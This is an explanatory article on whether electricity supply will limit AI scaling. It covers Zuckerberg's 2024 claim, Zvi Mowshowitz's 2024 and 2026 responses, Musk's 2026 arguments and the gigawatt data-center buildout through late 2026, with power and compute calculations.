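# Will energy limits slow AI scaling? Zuckerberg's 2024 claim, Zvi Mowshowitz's assessment and the record since

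## What Zuckerberg claimed in April 2024

Large AI models run on thousands of specialized chips in data centers that draw a lot of electricity, and each generation of models has needed more chips. People in the industry disagree about whether the electricity supply will hold AI back. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made one of the best-known statements on the subject on 18 April 2024, the day Meta released the first of its Llama 3 language models. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI companies would run into energy limits before they ran out of reasons to spend money. Patel published the 78-minute conversation, which includes about eight minutes on energy, as *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024) with a full transcript.

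### Why AI needs power

A developer makes a model in a training run, a long computation in which chips process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Researchers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Inference is the use of the finished model, whether to answer a question or to generate data. One answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but almost half the world uses Meta's products, and Zuckerberg thought Meta probably did far more inference for each unit of training than most other AI companies.

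More training compute has tended to produce better models. Epoch AI, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year and credited it with a significant part of the improvement in AI. Chips improve as well, though more slowly. In a later analysis with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI estimated that leading AI chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year. Training runs had also been getting longer, which spreads the work over more days. The rates combine by division:

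growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

If compute grows 4.5-fold in a year while efficiency and duration each grow 1.4-fold, the power needed for the largest run grows about 2.3-fold. Epoch AI observed growth of 2.2-fold a year.

Zuckerberg, like nearly everyone in this debate, said "energy" where an engineer would say "power". Companies buy energy by the kilowatt-hour, but developers struggle to get enough power, which is the rate at which a site can draw energy, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball (2024) estimated that electricity for 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of the time, would cost about $124 million a year. The servers cost more than $4 billion, so a company that can afford them can afford the electricity even at double the price.

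Training also needs its power in one place, or nearly so, because the chips in a cluster (a set working on one job) constantly exchange results, and distance slows the exchange. The chips also act in step, which strains the grid. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, highlighted a passage in Meta's Llama 3 paper reporting that when tens of thousands of chips pause or restart together, a site's power demand can change by tens of megawatts at once.

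### The claim

Patel had asked what the world would look like if nothing held progress back. Zuckerberg replied that something would, and that for the past few years it had been chips, because companies couldn't buy enough of them even when they had the money. He thought that shortage was easing, so companies were preparing to spend heavily on data centers. At some point, he said, the spending would stop being worth it, but "I actually think before we hit that, you're going to run into energy constraints."

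Zuckerberg expected companies to reach the power limit before the capital limit. The capital limit he had in mind was the point at which spending more on data centers would no longer pay for itself, not the point at which companies would run out of cash.

He cited permits and construction time. Large power plants need government approval, and so do the transmission lines that carry their output across public and private land. He spoke of "many years of lead time". *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, a later article by Lynette Bye in the magazine *Asterisk*, gives lead times that vary widely by type of project. Transmission lines in the United States typically take around ten years, and holdouts among 1,700 landowners have stalled one line between Kansas and Indiana for over a decade. The country's newest nuclear reactor, in Georgia, took from 2013 to 2024. Gas plants take roughly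 three to five years, and a company that builds one beside its own data center doesn't need a long transmission line.

Zuckerberg said energy was already limiting Meta, which would "probably build out bigger clusters" if it could get the power. Patel asked whether a trillion dollars would solve the problem. Zuckerberg replied, "I think it's time," meaning that the constraint was time rather than money.

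That reply matters because if money can only buy a gigawatt several years from now, even the richest company has to wait, whereas a gigawatt available this year would be just another cost. Epoch AI came to a similar view four months later, estimating that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get significantly more power by planning three to five years ahead.

Zuckerberg said that many data centers ran at 50 or 100 MW and that a big one might reach 150 MW. Nobody had yet built a 1 GW data center, he said, comparing it to a sizable nuclear plant used only to train a model. He predicted that such a site was "only a matter of time but it's not going to be next year", which ruled out 2025. The power record for a single site has since doubled about every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that pace, 150 MW becomes 1 GW in a little over two years.

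Patel offered a possible counterexample, a 950 MW Amazon site, but Zuckerberg didn't know the details. Patel most likely meant a campus in Pennsylvania where, according to Epoch AI, Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from the nuclear plant next door. Amazon was buying only 300 MW at the time, so the campus was not a gigawatt data center. Two utilities were challenging the deal and wanted to hold Amazon to that 300 MW.

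Patel's other objection was stronger. He asked why any site would need a gigawatt if a company could split one training run across several. Zuckerberg called this "a big question" and then partly changed the subject. He suspected that more and more of what people call training would be models generating synthetic data for the next model, which is really inference. Epoch AI considers inference naturally suited to scattered sites. If Zuckerberg was right about the shift, the power limit at any single site matters less than he suggested, although the total supply of power still matters.

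He hedged these claims more than later retellings suggest. He told Patel that nobody in the industry could say for sure that scaling would continue at its current rate, but he thought it likely enough to justify investing $100 billion or more. He also conceded that bottlenecks might now be overcome quickly because so much effort was going into removing them.

### From slow construction to slow AI

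Zuckerberg also thought "all these physical constraints" made it unlikely that AI would go from somewhat intelligent to extremely intelligent overnight, as some people fear. He thought people would have time to adjust.

Patel returned to the point by describing a loop in which a model generates data to train a smarter model, which then generates better data, and so on over months or years. Zuckerberg agreed that this could work within the limits of a given model design. But he argued that software always ends up constrained by the chips it runs on, and that the energy available for inference limits how big models can be. "I don't think the runaway case is a particularly likely one," he said.

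Slow permits alone don't establish this. AI's abilities would also have to depend so closely on hardware that a power shortage would slow progress. Earlier in the conversation, Zuckerberg gave some evidence against such a close dependence when he said that the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion. A model a ninth of the size needs roughly a ninth of the computing for each word it produces, and therefore much less electricity. Long training on a lot of data probably accounts for part of the gain, and that training used power too. Still, Meta got most of the old model's ability in a model that takes a fraction of the power to run, without needing a new power plant.

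The word "overnight" makes Zuckerberg's case easier. If a leap in intelligence needs ten times the chips, and the electricity for them takes four years to arrive, the leap won't happen within a week. The physical argument is much weaker against a rise over two or three years.

### What a gigawatt buys

A short calculation turns power into training compute:

training compute = (site power ÷ power per chip) × operations per second × utilization × seconds

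The number of H100s that one gigawatt can run depends on what the power per chip includes. An H100 alone draws 700 watts. Patel and Nishball add about 575 watts for each chip's share of the server, then roughly 10% for storage and networking, which comes to 1.4 kilowatts before cooling. Epoch AI includes cooling and power distribution losses and gets 1.7 kilowatts. One gigawatt can therefore run about 700,000 H100s if it all goes to computing equipment, or about 590,000 if it also has to cover cooling and distribution losses.

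Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, the usual format at the time. It can't sustain that rate, because chips wait for data and for each other, and some break. Patel and Nishball put actual utilization at 40% for very large runs. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modeling AI infrastructure, cites 38–43% from Meta's own report of training on 16,384 H100s. A reasonable training time is 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, since estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, range from 90 to 100 days.

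700,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

If the gigawatt includes power for cooling, the result falls to about 2.0 × 10²⁷. With 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed at slightly lower utilization, it rises to about 4.2 × 10²⁷.

The method can be checked against an actual training run, that of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, which was still in training when Zuckerberg spoke. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports that the run used up to 16,000 H100s from a cluster of 24,000. Over the 72 days that Epoch AI reports, at 40% utilization, the formula gives 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

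The power figures are less consistent. Epoch AI first put the Llama run at 27 MW, but its later table lists 22 MW, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The same table lists 19 MW for GPT-4, while Bye cites a reported 30 MW.

| | Power | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19–30 MW | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22–27 MW | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
| 150 MW site, H100s for 100 days | 150 MW | 3.0–3.6 × 10²⁶ | about 15 |
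| 1 GW site, H100s for 100 days | 1,000 MW | 2.0–2.4 × 10²⁷ | about 100 |

By this estimate, a big data center of April 2024 could have supported a training run about 15 times the size of GPT-4's, if a company had been able to fill it with H100s. Zuckerberg recalled that Meta's two largest training clusters held 22,000 to 24,000 chips each, so each needed at most about 40 MW, far less than a 150 MW site could supply. But Patel and Nishball wrote in June 2024 that no single data center building could take a new 150 MW cluster, and that Elon Musk's company xAI was converting an old factory in Memphis for lack of other options.

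Power would become a tighter constraint as training runs grew. At 2.2-fold growth a year, a 27 MW run becomes a 150 MW run in a little over two years and a 1 GW run in about four and a half. A gas plant takes three to five years and a transmission line takes ten. A company that wanted a gigawatt on schedule therefore had to start planning at about the time Zuckerberg was speaking, and if it needed a new long-distance line, it was already late.

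### How the claim hardened

Coverage of the interview soon dropped Zuckerberg's hedges. The Tom's Hardware article *AI GPU bottleneck has eased, but now power will constrain AI growth* stayed fairly close to his remarks and presented energy as the next bottleneck. But it described the chip shortage as basically over, while he had said it was "sort of getting less".

The trade publication DatacenterDynamics went further than Zuckerberg, reporting that he had "confirmed" that energy constraints "have become the largest bottleneck". He had described a future limit and compared it only with capital. The article also stated that these constraints had held back Meta's own construction, but its example, Meta's decision in late 2022 to scrap unfinished facilities in favor of a new design for AI, doesn't show a shortage of electricity.

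DatacenterDynamics correctly noted that Zuckerberg was echoing the industry. SemiAnalysis likewise argued in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* that a lack of data center capacity was limiting AI construction more than a lack of chips.

Others used similar figures to forecast AI progress. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put data centers at 10 to 100 MW, with the largest at 150 MW. It estimated that a training run with ten times more chips than GPT-5 would need 1 to 2.5 GW at one site. Because no such site existed and building one would take years, the author concluded that fast scaling would end with GPT-5. The author later added a note saying this was probably wrong because a run could be split across several data centers, a possibility Patel had raised with Zuckerberg.

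Zuckerberg said in the interview that he was preparing to spend tens of billions of dollars and was "very optimistic" that AI would keep improving quickly. Social media users summarized the interview as "AI winter is here", which is close to the opposite, since an AI winter is a period when progress and funding both dry up. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was more careful in *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg* (2024), calling the idea that energy would soon stifle growth "an interesting theory".

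## Zvi Mowshowitz's assessment in 2024 and 2026

Zvi Mowshowitz is a former trader and professional *Magic: The Gathering* player whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covers AI news at length. He thinks advanced AI could well kill everyone, so he has more reason than most people to hope something slows it down.

Mowshowitz's post on the Zuckerberg interview, written a few days after it came out, was mostly about open models. Meta publishes the weights (the parameters) of its Llama models, so anyone can download, run and retrain them, and Meta can't take them back. Mowshowitz wanted to know at what point Zuckerberg would stop releasing them, and energy came up as part of the explanation for why Zuckerberg seemed so relaxed. In Mowshowitz's summary, Zuckerberg thought AI had a long way to go before it became more than a tool. Mowshowitz added that there would be "a lot of advantages"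 if energy did hold AI back.

That statement is conditional, so it doesn't commit him to the theory. Elsewhere in the post, he called the market foolish after Nvidia's shares fell 10% on no direct news. This suggests that he didn't expect a power shortage to constrain the industry soon, since selling Nvidia would have been sensible if companies were about to run out of places to power new chips. The remark is only weak evidence, though, because he was writing about investors rather than electricity.

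### Scarce power as a way to govern AI

The energy claim came up again later in the post, in a discussion of what to do if open models become dangerous. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, hoped that society could live with such models being available if it kept large amounts of computing power away from rogue users. Mowshowitz compared the options to those in a pandemic, when governments can let the disease spread, try to limit the damage as it spreads, or suppress it early. He thought that governments had settled for limiting the damage of Covid-19, with poor results, and that Critch's plan would repeat the mistake.

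Suppression here means stopping sufficiently capable models before anyone releases them. If Zuckerberg was right about energy, Mowshowitz wrote, "this is a very practical option, even more so than I previously thought." He didn't specify how capable a model would have to be to justify suppression, but he wasn't calling for it for the models of 2024. He put the existential risk from the two Llama 3 models already released at close to zero. For the planned 400-billion-parameter version, he put the chance that it would be directly safe above 99% but below 99.9%. He thought Llama 4 would probably be fine too, but noticed that he wasn't confident about it.

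Mowshowitz went straight from the premise about energy to the conclusion about policy. The steps in between are probably something like this:

1. Energy limits how much AI a company can build. (Zuckerberg's claim, which Mowshowitz takes as his premise.)
2. A dangerous model needs a very large training run. (Supplied.)
3. A run that large draws hundreds of megawatts at one site or a few linked sites, and only a few companies can get that much. (Supplied.)
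4. Nobody can hide such a site or run it without permits, so a government can find its owner and set conditions. (Supplied.)
5. A government can therefore stop a dangerous open model before its release. (Mowshowitz.)

Governments already track much smaller sites than these. The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is enough to run about 360 chips, which could do roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, a seventeenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The reports cover energy use rather than what the computers are doing, but there is a precedent for asking about that too in Quebec, where the public utility, Hydro-Québec, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency miners using 50 kilowatts or more. A customer's charges can change if they applied for another use and turn out to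 be mining.

Mowshowitz thought suppression would be easier than Critch's plan because, while both require control over large data centers, Critch's plan also requires monitoring how people use models that have already been released. He guessed that this would mean monitoring personal computers or even phones, since many small machines on a network can do the work of a large one. Scarce power doesn't make that monitoring easier, because a phone draws only a few watts.

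A company that wants to avoid controls on grid connections can generate its own electricity. Musk's xAI did so with truck-mounted gas turbines and engines, and SemiAnalysis counted over 500 MW of turbines near its data centers. SemiAnalysis also reports that many leading developers are planning on-site plants of 5 GW or more in Texas, where permits for gas are easier to get. But a gas plant of that size is hard to hide, and it still needs a permit. When xAI had permit trouble in Tennessee, it built its power plant a few miles away in Mississippi and ran high-voltage lines back across the border. A company can avoid a stricter state's rules this way, but a federal rule would apply in both states.

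Efficiency is a more serious problem for the argument, because it undermines the assumption that a dangerous model needs a huge training run. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, while chips do 40% more computing per watt, the power needed falls 2.8-fold a year. A model that takes a gigawatt to train today would take about 130 MW in two years and 16 MW in four, which is less than GPT-4 used. The halving is only an assumption, but any steady improvement would eventually have the same effect. A government with control over large power users could delay a particular danger by some years, but only if it kept lowering its threshold.

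The Llama models show that it also matters which use of power a rule covers. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion:

Llama 2 70B: 6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

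A limit on training power would therefore have affected the two models equally. A limit on the power used to run models would have constrained the newer one far less, because it is so much smaller. After an open release, only this second kind of limit is still possible. This supports Mowshowitz's preference for acting before release, though it doesn't make the control last any longer.

### The disagreement behind the energy claim

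Zuckerberg could be calm about an energy limit because he didn't expect AI to become drastically different from a product. He told Patel that intelligence seemed separable from consciousness and agency, which made AI "a super valuable tool". He also said that Meta hadn't committed to releasing everything, and would hold back a model if its capabilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. Mowshowitz therefore wasn't sure that they disagreed much about where to draw that line, though they did disagree about whether AI would reach it soon.

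The heads of rival labs were predicting much bigger jumps. A pseudonymous commentator, Ate-a-Pi, had suggested that Meta could be realistic because it could fund itself, whereas the others had to hype AI to raise money. Mowshowitz granted that this mattered at the margin, and pointed out that Zuckerberg had a motive too, since he would love it if Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic found it harder to raise capital. But he was confident that most of the disagreement was real on both sides. He wrote that the people who expected big jumps might turn out to be bluffing, but he was confident that "they think their hand is good."

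To settle it, he endorsed a test proposed by the writer Daniel Jeffries, which was to see how good GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, would be. He thought a very good or very disappointing model would be very strong evidence, but that everyone would be "left hanging" if it fell in between. He also warned against treating a late release as a sign that progress had stalled, because OpenAI might take its time and release smaller improvements along the way. Each month of waiting should shift opinion only slightly, and he didn't expect the shift to be big until some way into 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August of that year.

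This is a poor test of the energy claim. A disappointing GPT-5 could have resulted from a shortage of power, but also from a shortage of good data, a failed method or a decision to train a smaller model. An excellent one could have resulted from better methods on the same hardware. Mowshowitz made a related point when he called training compute potential strength, which a company needs skill to turn into a useful model. He noted that plenty of companies had used a lot of compute and not got their money's worth. GPT-5 could show whether AI was still improving fast, which he and Zuckerberg disagreed about, but not how power affected that progress.

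### Musk's argument and the reply

Mowshowitz wrote about electricity again in February 2026, after Elon Musk gave an interview to Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Ma (2026), in *Fortune*, dates the interview to 5 February, and Patel published the transcript as *Elon Musk* (2026). Musk wanted to put data centers in orbit, and Patel began by asking why, since energy makes up only 10–15% of the total cost of owning one. Musk replied that the problem was getting electricity at all. He said that outside China, electrical output was more or less flat, while chip output was "growing pretty much exponentially".

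This is close to what Zuckerberg had said, but Musk had since built a gigawatt of power for xAI and had more detailed complaints. A utility takes a year just to study a large connection. A company that builds its own gas plant has to find turbines, and Musk said these were sold out through 2030. He traced the shortage to the turbines' blades and vanes, which only three companies in the world cast. Solar panels would be easier, but US tariffs on imported ones came to several hundred percent. He guessed that chips would start piling up towards the end of 2026 because companies wouldn't be able to turn them on in large clusters. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips* that Musk gave much the same warning in March.

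Musk also said that newcomers underestimate how much generation a data center needs. By his figures a gigawatt supports about 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 3 kilowatts for each. That includes 40% extra for cooling on the hottest day in Memphis, and another 20–25% so that some generators can be offline for servicing:

3.0 kW ÷ (1.4 × 1.25) ≈ 1.7 kW

The chip and its share of processors, storage and networking use 1.7 kilowatts, and the rest is spare capacity for days when conditions are bad. A company that can't rely on the grid has to build that spare capacity itself.

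Comparing flat electricity output with exponential growth in chips is less decisive than it sounds, because AI was still a small user of electricity. Patel put the world's AI computing at 20–25 GW, and Musk put average US electricity use at 500 GW. If AI capacity doubled every year, it would take about four and a half years to match US use. Flat output would become unworkable well before then, but it doesn't explain why a company would struggle to power a single new site in 2026. The magazine Works in Progress gives a better explanation. It says the availability of electricity is the main bottleneck in the US even though there is no energy shortage, because the hard part is connecting all the new data centers.

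In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz responded to the flat-output argument that flat output was very obviously "a policy choice, and something we can change if we want to". He blamed the lack of building on regulations, but also on economics.

He didn't elaborate on the economics. Part of the explanation may be that data center companies long had little need for new equipment. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, they spent two decades taking over power infrastructure left behind by closed American factories, and only recently had to build from scratch. The regulatory part is easier to document. Permits and tariffs, two of Musk's main complaints, are matters of government policy. In a policy paper, Anthropic asked for faster permits for gas, nuclear and geothermal plants, quicker environmental reviews and the lease of federal land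 for data centers. CSIS, a Washington think tank, likewise argues in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* that the federal government should reorganize permitting around getting power to sites quickly.

New laws won't immediately increase the supply of turbines, though. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* puts the wait for large transformers at two to four years and says that delivery times for gas turbines have stretched toward seven years. A country that decides in 2026 to build much more may not see all the results until the early 2030s. Flat output in 2026 was a policy choice in the sense that people could have chosen otherwise years before, but that doesn't help a company whose chips are waiting for power. Mowshowitz didn't go through Musk's list of missing components, but wrote that he couldn't trust Musk's judgment or honesty on these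 matters. That is a reason to look for other evidence, which on turbines mostly supports Musk.

Mowshowitz was blunter about space. Musk predicted that within 36 months, and perhaps 30, orbit would be by far the cheapest place to put AI. He said solar panels produce about five times as much power there and need no batteries for the night. Mowshowitz answered "No", though he allowed that unlikely things do happen and cited the prediction market Manifold, which gave it a 19% chance. He had already told readers that a timeline from Musk "means nothing". Musk's longer forecast, of a few hundred gigawatts launched every year by 2031, is even harder to believe. Patel worked out that even 100 GW a year would take about 10,000 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket, more than one an hour. When Patel asked why this would be easier than making more turbines on Earth, Musk told him to try making them.

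### Whether the two posts are consistent

Mowshowitz sounds more dismissive in 2026 than in 2024, but he was answering a different claim. Zuckerberg had said that permits and construction would hold companies back for years, so he already treated the limit as partly the government's doing. Musk argued that electricity on Earth couldn't scale far enough and that AI would have to leave the planet. Mowshowitz could find the first idea interesting and reject the second without changing his mind. The limit can also be real even if flat output is a policy choice, because bad policy can stop a power plant as effectively as a lack of fuel. He didn't tell Musk that companies had all the power they needed.

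The two posts are in tension on governance. In 2024 Mowshowitz thought scarce power would make it more practical to stop dangerous models. If the scarcity comes from policy, a government can also end it, and AI companies are asking for that. Cheap and plentiful power would let more companies do large training runs, so a regulator would have more of them to watch. The government could still attach safety conditions to permits, but a government that sees electricity as the main limit on its lead in AI is more likely to approve them quickly than to ask what the power is for.

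## Power and construction from 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated how large a training run the power supply would allow, which Zuckerberg had not done. If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, the largest run of 2030 would use around 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints that might prevent this would permit.

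| Possible limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1–5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (the minimum time per training step) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that the 2030 run was likely feasible, and that power would probably limit it first, followed by chip manufacturing.

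To estimate the power needed, it started from the 27 MW of the Llama 3.1 405B run. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but chips would be 4 times as efficient, 8-bit numbers would double that, and the run would last 3 times as long:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

For the supply, it assumed that US data center capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW. Other uses, such as web services, would take 60 GW and leave 30 GW for AI. The company with the largest share might hold a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run:

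30 GW × 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 8 GW

That is barely enough, and the uncertainty range ran from 2 to 45 GW. The growth rate was the weakest assumption because it rested on forecasts by utilities and banks that had barely begun to plan for AI. Epoch AI called its figure arguably conservative, and it was right. By late 2026 the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks, most of them in the United States, had 20.4 GW of total capacity, including 15.7 GW for computing equipment. Those figures are about two thirds and half of the 30 GW expected for 2030.

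Forecasts of demand were rising too. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, forecast that the largest training run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. The two organizations expected total US AI power demand to grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Anthropic expected the country to need 50 GW for AI by 2028. Only part of this power has to be in one place, since training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's power by Epoch AI's estimate.

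### Longer waits for bigger sites

When Zuckerberg returned to Patel's podcast in 2025, he talked more about time than about energy. A gigawatt cluster "just takes time", he said. Nvidia has to get its new systems working reliably, and then the company building the cluster has to design the network, put up the building, get permits and find the energy, perhaps from gas turbines, which have their own supply chain. He recalled the 2024 conversation and again used these delays to argue against a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

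Zuckerberg now saw energy as one of several bottlenecks, though, and expected that solving one would expose another. Meta's ads team, for example, already had more good ideas for experiments than it had computing power or users to test them on. A new power plant would help with the shortage of computing power but not the shortage of users.

Epoch AI made a similar argument in 2025, with figures for how long each kind of expansion takes. A company can rent a small amount of computing almost immediately and buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year. An ordinary large data center takes one to two years, and a site of over 1 GW takes one to three years. A very large power plant takes two to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in a company's total computing capacity adds about a year.

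The delay matters more because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see whether it makes money and then decide on the next one, so a longer wait postpones every later decision. The trend at the time implied that one company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI moved that date to about 2035 to account for the added lead times. It said the extra delay per tenfold increase might be only half as long, and that companies could shorten it by applying for permits before they had the funding.

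### What companies built

Musk's xAI led on construction speed, building the first stage of its Memphis cluster, Colossus, in 122 days in 2024. That stage had about 100,000 H100s, which need 140 to 170 MW at 1.4 to 1.7 kilowatts each. xAI doubled the site over the following months, and Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) put the expanded site at about 300 MW. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the site now has 340 MW for computing equipment, and Anthropic rents all of it.

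xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2, also in Memphis, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site could run 239 MW of computing equipment by October 2025, 490 MW by April 2026 and 946 MW by mid-June. Reaching that last level, about 11 times the computing capacity of the original Colossus, took 15 and a half months, compared with four for the original. Epoch AI's rule that each tenfold increase in capacity adds a year predicts a difference of 12 and a half months, and the actual difference was 11 and a half. Even the fastest builder in the industry needed more time for a larger site, though two sites built by one company are thin evidence.

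Whether a site has reached a gigawatt depends on what the figure includes. IT power is the capacity available to the computing equipment. Total site power also includes cooling and electrical losses, and is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times as high, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast when five sites would reach 1 GW of total power. The table compares those forecasts with Epoch AI's latest estimates, with total power calculated at both 1.2 and 1.4 times IT power.

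| Site (main user) | IT power, late 2026 | Total power | Forecast date for 1 GW total | Reached 1 GW total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,240–1,450 MW | January 2026 | about March 2026 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (xAI, Anthropic) | 1,246 MW | 1,500–1,740 MW | February 2026 | by June 2026 |
| Fairwater, near Atlanta (Microsoft, OpenAI) | 636 MW | 760–890 MW | March 2026 (borderline) | not yet |
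| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 676 MW | 810–950 MW | May 2026 | not yet |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 824 MW | 990–1,150 MW | July 2026 | about November 2026 |

The March date for New Carlisle is an inference from the computing capacity Epoch AI lists for that month. Amazon started building there in September 2024, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025), so the site took about 18 months to reach a gigawatt. By the stricter measure of IT power, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists New Carlisle as passing 1 GW on 19 October 2026, and Colossus 2 followed in November or early December. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI works largely from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, and about one in five of its estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

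All five sites missed their forecast dates. The three that have reached a gigawatt were two to four months late. Abilene, the first site in OpenAI's Stargate program, had only about 300 MW running in April 2026. On 28 October Epoch AI revised its estimate of the site's IT power from 421 MW to 618 MW, and on 1 November it recorded further construction that brought the site to 824 MW.

Meta's two big projects show the shortage of power most clearly. Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017, and Meta started converting it for AI in early 2025, putting chips in weatherproof tents to save construction time. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes infrared drone video from 31 August 2026 in which four of the six tents beside one gas plant were running, along with about 69% of the plant's turbines. A dozen more tents further north looked finished, but none had power. Half of them were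 due to start in November, once a second gas plant was ready. The other half could stand empty for two years, because they may have to wait for a third plant that Meta doesn't expect until the third quarter of 2028.

Hyperion, in rural Louisiana, is much larger. When Meta announced it in December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the utility Entergy was planning three gas plants for it, totaling 2,262 MW. In March 2026 Meta agreed to pay for seven more. The ten plants will have 7.5 GW, and Fortune (2026) calculated that this would add over 30% to the capacity of Louisiana's grid. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* reports that three of the nine main buildings were complete by September 2026 and others were nearly complete, but the site had no computing capacity running. Epoch AI now expects the first 1,117 MW at the end of 2028, when Entergy expects to finish the first two plants. A year earlier,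 Epoch AI had expected the first phase in January 2028.

### Getting round the grid

Colossus 2 and Hyperion differ mainly in how they get their electricity. Meta is waiting for a utility to build full-sized power plants, while xAI used whatever it could rent, buy or move. The project tracker Cleanview records mobile generators arriving at the first Colossus in June 2024, three months before the first chips came on, followed by large battery installations. xAI also paid for its own substations, at $24 million each. *The Factory That Changed Everything* reports that this cut the work to 97 days, from the 12 to 18 months the local utility takes.

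Mississippi state regulators let xAI run gas turbines for a year without a permit at the plant that powers Colossus 2, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. In March 2026 they approved 41 permanent turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW.

The Abilene data center started on its own gas plant and planned to connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Each of the first two gas plants at Prometheus has batteries and, according to Cleanview, 30 small turbines and engines of several models. Together, the two plants have a rated output of 400 MW.

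Small turbines cost more but arrive sooner. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) gives examples of turbines based on jet engines that cost over 50% more than the large, efficient plants utilities prefer. A small turbine can be running 18 to 24 months after the order, while a large plant takes 36 to 48. A site without a grid connection also has to buy spare generators, as Musk's figures for Memphis showed. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of work by the International Energy Agency (IEA), lists fuel shortages as another risk.

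This approach works best for the first companies to try it. The same newsletter puts the wait for a gas turbine at five years. Developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site power but are building only 5.6 GW. Orders for turbines to power data centers rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Manufacturers could build more factories, but a turbine factory has to earn back its cost over decades. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay on the buildout estimates that at normal profit margins, a new factory makes sense only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Manufacturers that doubt it will last that long will expand cautiously.

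Local opposition can also slow a project. Environmental and civil rights groups took legal action over xAI's unpermitted turbines in Memphis, where residents blamed them for bad air. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the planning commission in Wilmington, Ohio, shelved a proposed Amazon data center because of "unanswered questions". The same article describes "phantom" projects, whose developers ask for power without firm plans to build. Their requests inflate the queue beyond real demand.

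Two other methods need no new turbines. One is to use the grid's spare capacity. Utilities build for demand on the hottest afternoons, so most of the time they have extra power that data centers can use if they agree to cut back at the peaks. Epoch AI cites a study that found room for 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%. Epoch AI warns that the study may be too optimistic, but Google has already signed agreements of this kind in Indiana and Tennessee.

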